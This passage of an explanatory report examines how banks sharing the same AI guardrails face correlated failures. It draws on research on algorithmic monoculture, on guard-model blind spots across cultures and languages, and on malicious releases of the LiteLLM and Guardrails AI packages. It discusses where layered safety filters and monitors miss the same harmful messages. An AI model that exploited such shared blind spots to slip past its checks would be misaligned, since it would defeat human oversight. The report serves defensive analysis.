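With p at 5%, one filter lets through 50 of every 1,000 harmful messages. Two filters together let through two or three if their errors are unrelated, and about 26 if the correlation is 0.5. In the correlated case the second filter is still useful, but if the bank multiplied the two miss rates together, its estimate would be about a tenth of the true number. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found that rates measured one safeguard at a time understated both what a whole stack let through and how many harmless requests it refused.

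The bank can estimate the correlation by running both filters on its 300 labelled harmful messages. If each filter misses 15 messages, and eight of those are missed by both, the correlation is about 0.5. Unrelated filters would share fewer than one miss on average.

### People whom every system fails

Much of the theory of algorithmic monoculture concerns hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The evaluators are less accurate than the algorithm, but their mistakes are independent. A firm picked at random hires its top candidate first, and the other then hires the highest-ranked candidate left on its own list.

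If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. A fresh ranking would give it an independent opinion about who is best. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly mild conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the evaluators but leaves the two firms with worse hires overall than if neither had used it, even though each firm does best to adopt it regardless of what its rival does. This happens without any unexpected shock.

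The theorem doesn't apply directly to guardrails because its two firms compete for the same people, whereas one bank's decision to block a message doesn't change which messages another bank receives. Even in hiring, the loss may be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large it can get in one kind of market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But private and public interests can still differ with guardrails, because a bank choosing a popular guard model has little reason to consider the customers who will now have trouble at two banks instead of one.

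Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, started from those customers instead of the firms. Their measure of homogenisation is:

H = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

H would be 1 if errors were unrelated, and it is about 10.5 for the two correlated filters above. The team then tested whether systems that share components fail the same people more often. Systems that shared training data reliably did, while those built on the same pre-trained model did only sometimes, depending on how developers adapted the model. A bank comparing two guard models should therefore ask what data each maker used, as well as which base model.

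Commercial products can also fail on the same inputs. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems from companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft on eleven datasets, with three systems for each task. On one dataset for judging the sentiment of texts, the three systems had error rates of 11%, 15% and 18%. If their errors had been unrelated, all three would have been wrong on 0.3% of the texts, but they were all wrong on 6.5%.

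Competition did little to fix this. When Amazon's system improved on that dataset, it got 303 more texts right, but at least one of the other two systems was already right on each of them. Only 10% of all the improvements in the study were on cases that every other system had got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the possible improvements.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the danger is overstated. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 theorem.) The paper points out that if 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten end up without one whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. Monoculture changes which ten, but it isn't clear that it makes the exclusion of a whole social group more likely.

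This is a good answer for hiring, but it depends on the number of jobs being fixed. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that if each firm instead accepted everyone above a fixed score, people would have a better chance if the firms used different algorithms. Guardrails work this way, since each message passes or fails against a threshold and no customer takes another's place. The worry about exclusion is therefore stronger for guardrails than for hiring, which most of this theory is about.

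### How alike models' errors are

Running different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies. In a simulation of 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had picked applicants at random, 0.3% would have got none.

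*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting, with an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

Training that improves each model may also make models more alike. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open models from different companies choose between job applicants, both before and after post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. Post-training made the models better at picking qualified people, but the share of applicants whom all ten rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. After post-training, this share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% between demographic groups, mainly because most of the models had become less favourable to older applicants.

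Some pairs of models are much less alike than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to find them. They collected answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how well a compression program could pack two models' answers together. If C is the compressed size of a text and xy is the two texts joined, the distance between them is:

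distance = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Texts with common patterns have a low distance, because the program can reuse one text's patterns when it stores the other. After correcting for how often each character appears, Tieman and Markou compared the distances with shared wrong answers on ten benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, 48% lower. Comparing the meaning of the answers did almost nothing to predict shared failure. The method needs fairly long answers, so it wouldn't work on a guard model that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe". For that kind of model, the bank has to compare the misses directly.

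A serious objection to these measurements is that two models may fail on the same question simply because it is hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) adjusted for the difficulty of each question, and most of the excess agreement disappeared. Some correlations became slightly negative. But the adjustment can also hide real similarities between models, because a question that a whole family of models gets wrong looks like a hard question. When the researchers looked only at OpenAI's models, which presumably share much of their design and training, they again found almost no excess agreement. They couldn't determine whether the models failed together because the questions were hard or because the models were alike.

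A scam message that two filters miss does the same damage to a customer whether it was hard to spot or the filters had the same training. The cause matters to the bank, because replacing one of the filters would help only if the filters missed the message because of their shared training.

None of these studies tested guard models, for which there is less direct evidence. In Bloomberg's finance test, almost every set-up missed "Should I buy SPY today?". Kang and colleagues found that the guardrails they tested tend to let harmful items through to avoid false alarms, so they at least tend to make the same type of error. A guard model may also resemble the model it checks, and *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) warns that this can make the two fail together. Meta made Llama Guard 4 from a Llama 4 model, so a company whose assistant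 also runs on Llama 4 has a reason to test for shared failures.

### One list of harms for everybody

A guard model can follow its taxonomy perfectly and still fail people its makers didn't have in mind. Testers can't detect this from error correlations, because they count errors against labels from the same taxonomy.

The problem can start with who labels the data. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) sorts raters by cultural background and looks for items that exactly one group considers unsafe. If a developer leaves that group out, those items are labeled safe, and the omission affects every company that uses the resulting model.

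Test prompts can also be specific to one country. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) includes a Bengali request for an American politician's Social Security number, an identifier with no direct equivalent in some countries. If a default list of personal data includes Social Security numbers but not IBANs, it omits an identifier that a German bank needs it to cover.

*CuRSE-Bench* (2026) tested Llama Guard 4 on prompts for image generators. The model blocked 54% of harmful prompts that depend on a particular culture and 51% of those that people anywhere would recognise, so it did no worse overall on culture-specific harm. But its block rate was lowest in a culture-specific category where the harm is purely symbolic. Meta built the model to check conversations, so these results are only weak evidence of how it would perform in chat.

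Shared guardrails can also block too much. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) notes that toxicity classifiers can pick up their annotators' biases and give disproportionate scores to dialect and to language about identity. If every bank used the same classifier, people who write in a dialect it wrongly scores as toxic could have harmless messages blocked at all of them.

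Switching to another company's model may change little if the policy stays the same. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), models given the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky usually gave the same verdicts, and when they disagreed they tended to cite different rules. A bank that objects to a taxonomy's values will therefore probably need to change the policy, not just the model.

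### Flaws and malicious releases

Flaws in other open-source software have already affected many organizations at once. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the library that encrypted traffic for much of the web. It let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys, and it had been in released versions for two years. The monitoring company Netcraft estimated that about half a million trusted websites were vulnerable. Someone used the flaw to steal the social insurance numbers of about 900 people from Canada's tax agency. OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time and received about $2,000 a year in donations.

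Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to keep logs. Many companies didn't know they had Log4j because it came inside products they had bought. A US government review board reported that one federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response. The board expected vulnerable copies to stay in use for a decade or longer. Guardrails built into a firewall or a consultant's design create the same problem, since a bank can't fix a component it doesn't know it has.

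LiteLLM is a free gateway that lets an application use many model suppliers through one interface. On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of it, which stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. In that time they were downloaded 46,996 times, according to an analysis by Daniel Hnyk that Willison (2026) describes. Another 2,337 packages depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them had no version limit that would have excluded the malicious releases. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the compromise to Trivy, a security scanner.

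Seven weeks later an attacker did the same to a guardrail library. On 11 May a malicious version of Guardrails AI's package, 0.10.1, appeared on PyPI. Security researchers identified it within about two hours, according to the US vulnerability database, NVD (2026). NVD advises anyone who installed that version to replace every password and key their machine could reach. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026) attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP and classifies the malware as a worm, because it tried to spread to other packages.

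Guardrails AI found no evidence that attackers had taken user data through its own systems, though this doesn't rule out theft from users' machines. It also cancelled every key for Guardrails Hub, its catalogue of validators, according to an advisory reproduced by CIRCL (2026). So even customers who had never installed the bad version had to replace their keys within two days or lose service.

Accidental flaws can also be dangerous. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package* lists two in older versions of the library that could have let an outsider run code on a user's machine. Guardrails are attractive targets because they process every message, including the card numbers they are supposed to mask.

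### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security rules for hardware and software that companies put on the EU market. It divides the people behind a guardrail library into groups with very different duties.

| Who | Likely example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | NVIDIA, for its paid package | Secure design and default settings, a list of components, checks on other people's components, free security updates, incident reports |
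| Open-source steward | A foundation that gives lasting support to a library that businesses use | A written security policy, cooperation with authorities, reports on attacks it learns of through its role |
| Volunteer who doesn't make money from the code | A maintainer of the outside copy of LLM Guard | None |

Manufacturers normally have to provide security updates for at least five years. They can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, while stewards can't be fined. The bank may itself be a manufacturer because it distributes an app, and the Act also covers remote processing that the app needs to work. If so, the bank must take care when choosing free components and tell the maintainers about any vulnerability it finds in them.

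Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. Both malicious releases described above were gone well within 24 hours, so these reports help more with cleanup than with prevention. Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027.

Technical standards are only beginning to appear. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announced a standard in November that sets out general principles, from design to the end of support, with more than 30 standards in preparation. The Act deals mainly with security flaws. It would cover a malicious release, but a guard model's failure to catch investment tips in German probably isn't a "vulnerability" in the Act's sense.

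### What companies gain by sharing

Popular software has more people watching it. FutureSearch (2026), an outside company, was the first to report the LiteLLM compromise to PyPI. No outsiders would be checking a filter that a bank wrote for itself. Public code can still go unexamined for years, as Heartbleed showed, but once somebody found that flaw, a single fix worked for everyone who installed it.

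Companies can also pool their tests. If one bank runs 300 harmful messages through a filter and sees no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1%. If ten banks do this with the same model, policy and threshold and none sees a miss, their 3,000 combined results lower that limit to 0.1%. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination is easier to detect and correct when all the decisions come from one algorithm.

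Small companies gain the most from sharing a guardrail. Suppose 100 small banks would each build a filter that misses 20% of harmful messages, while a shared one misses 5%. An average of 20 banks would miss each message with their own filters, compared with five using the shared one, even though all 100 would sometimes fail at once. The shared filter is the better choice unless simultaneous failures do far more damage than the same number of scattered ones. That might happen if they overwhelmed the police or let a scam spread before anyone noticed, but it seems unlikely for most messages.

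### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Shared blind spot | Flawed or malicious package | One taxonomy's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second, different filter | Helps if its misses differ | Adds another package to protect | Helps only if its policy differs |
| Paid maintenance | Helps if it pays for retraining | Helps a lot | Little effect |
| Sharing incidents | Helps if companies share missed messages | Speeds up the response | Helps if companies share complaints too |
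| Fixed versions and a waiting period | No effect | Avoids short-lived malicious releases but delays fixes | No effect |
| The company's own written policy | Helps with harms the list omits | No effect | Helps a lot |

A second language model often adds less protection than it appears to. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a programming study in which a majority vote of five models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors were independent. In a clinical test, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that when models in groups of three failed, they tended to fail together and with high confidence. A bank might send a case to an employee whenever its two filters disagree, but *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) points out that this produces no alert when the models are wrong in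 the same way. The employee should therefore also review a random sample of the messages on which the filters agreed.

A different kind of check, such as a database lookup that confirms who owns a card, is more likely to help because it is unlikely to fail for the same reasons as a model that reads text. Makers could also try to train guard models that make different mistakes, although *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) examines theoretical limits on this approach. Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining several algorithms into one that everybody uses, which in theory can do at least as well as keeping them separate. They doubt that this is practical, and for guardrails it would also give attackers a single target instead of several.

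The most direct remedy for an abandoned library is to pay developers to maintain it. After Heartbleed, large technology companies paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers through the Linux Foundation. If fifty banks each gave €10,000 a year, the €500,000 would pay for a few engineers. Each bank would prefer that the others paid, so the money may have to come through a trade body that can bill its members.

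Banks can avoid most short-lived malicious releases by pinning the version they install and waiting a few days before accepting a new one. Users of LiteLLM's official packaged version escaped the March attack because it pinned its versions. But a bank that waited several days to install the Log4Shell fix would have been open to attack, so urgent security updates need a faster route with its own review.

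Information about a guard model's blind spots is harder to share than information about software flaws. Public databases list malicious packages, but they don't normally record that a guard model misses a certain kind of scam. Banks could collect the scam messages a model misses, remove the personal data and send them to the model's maintainers first, since fraudsters could also use a public list to learn what gets through. If every maker then trained on the same collection, their models might become more alike, as Bommasani and colleagues found with shared training data. The banks should reserve part of the collection for testing only.

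European supervisors can't easily tell how many banks share a guardrail. To find suppliers that many banks depend on, they check the contract registers required by DORA, but a free library probably won't be listed there. A hundred banks could therefore run the same abandoned library without any supervisor noticing. Supervisors could instead ask banks for their records of the open-source libraries behind their important functions.
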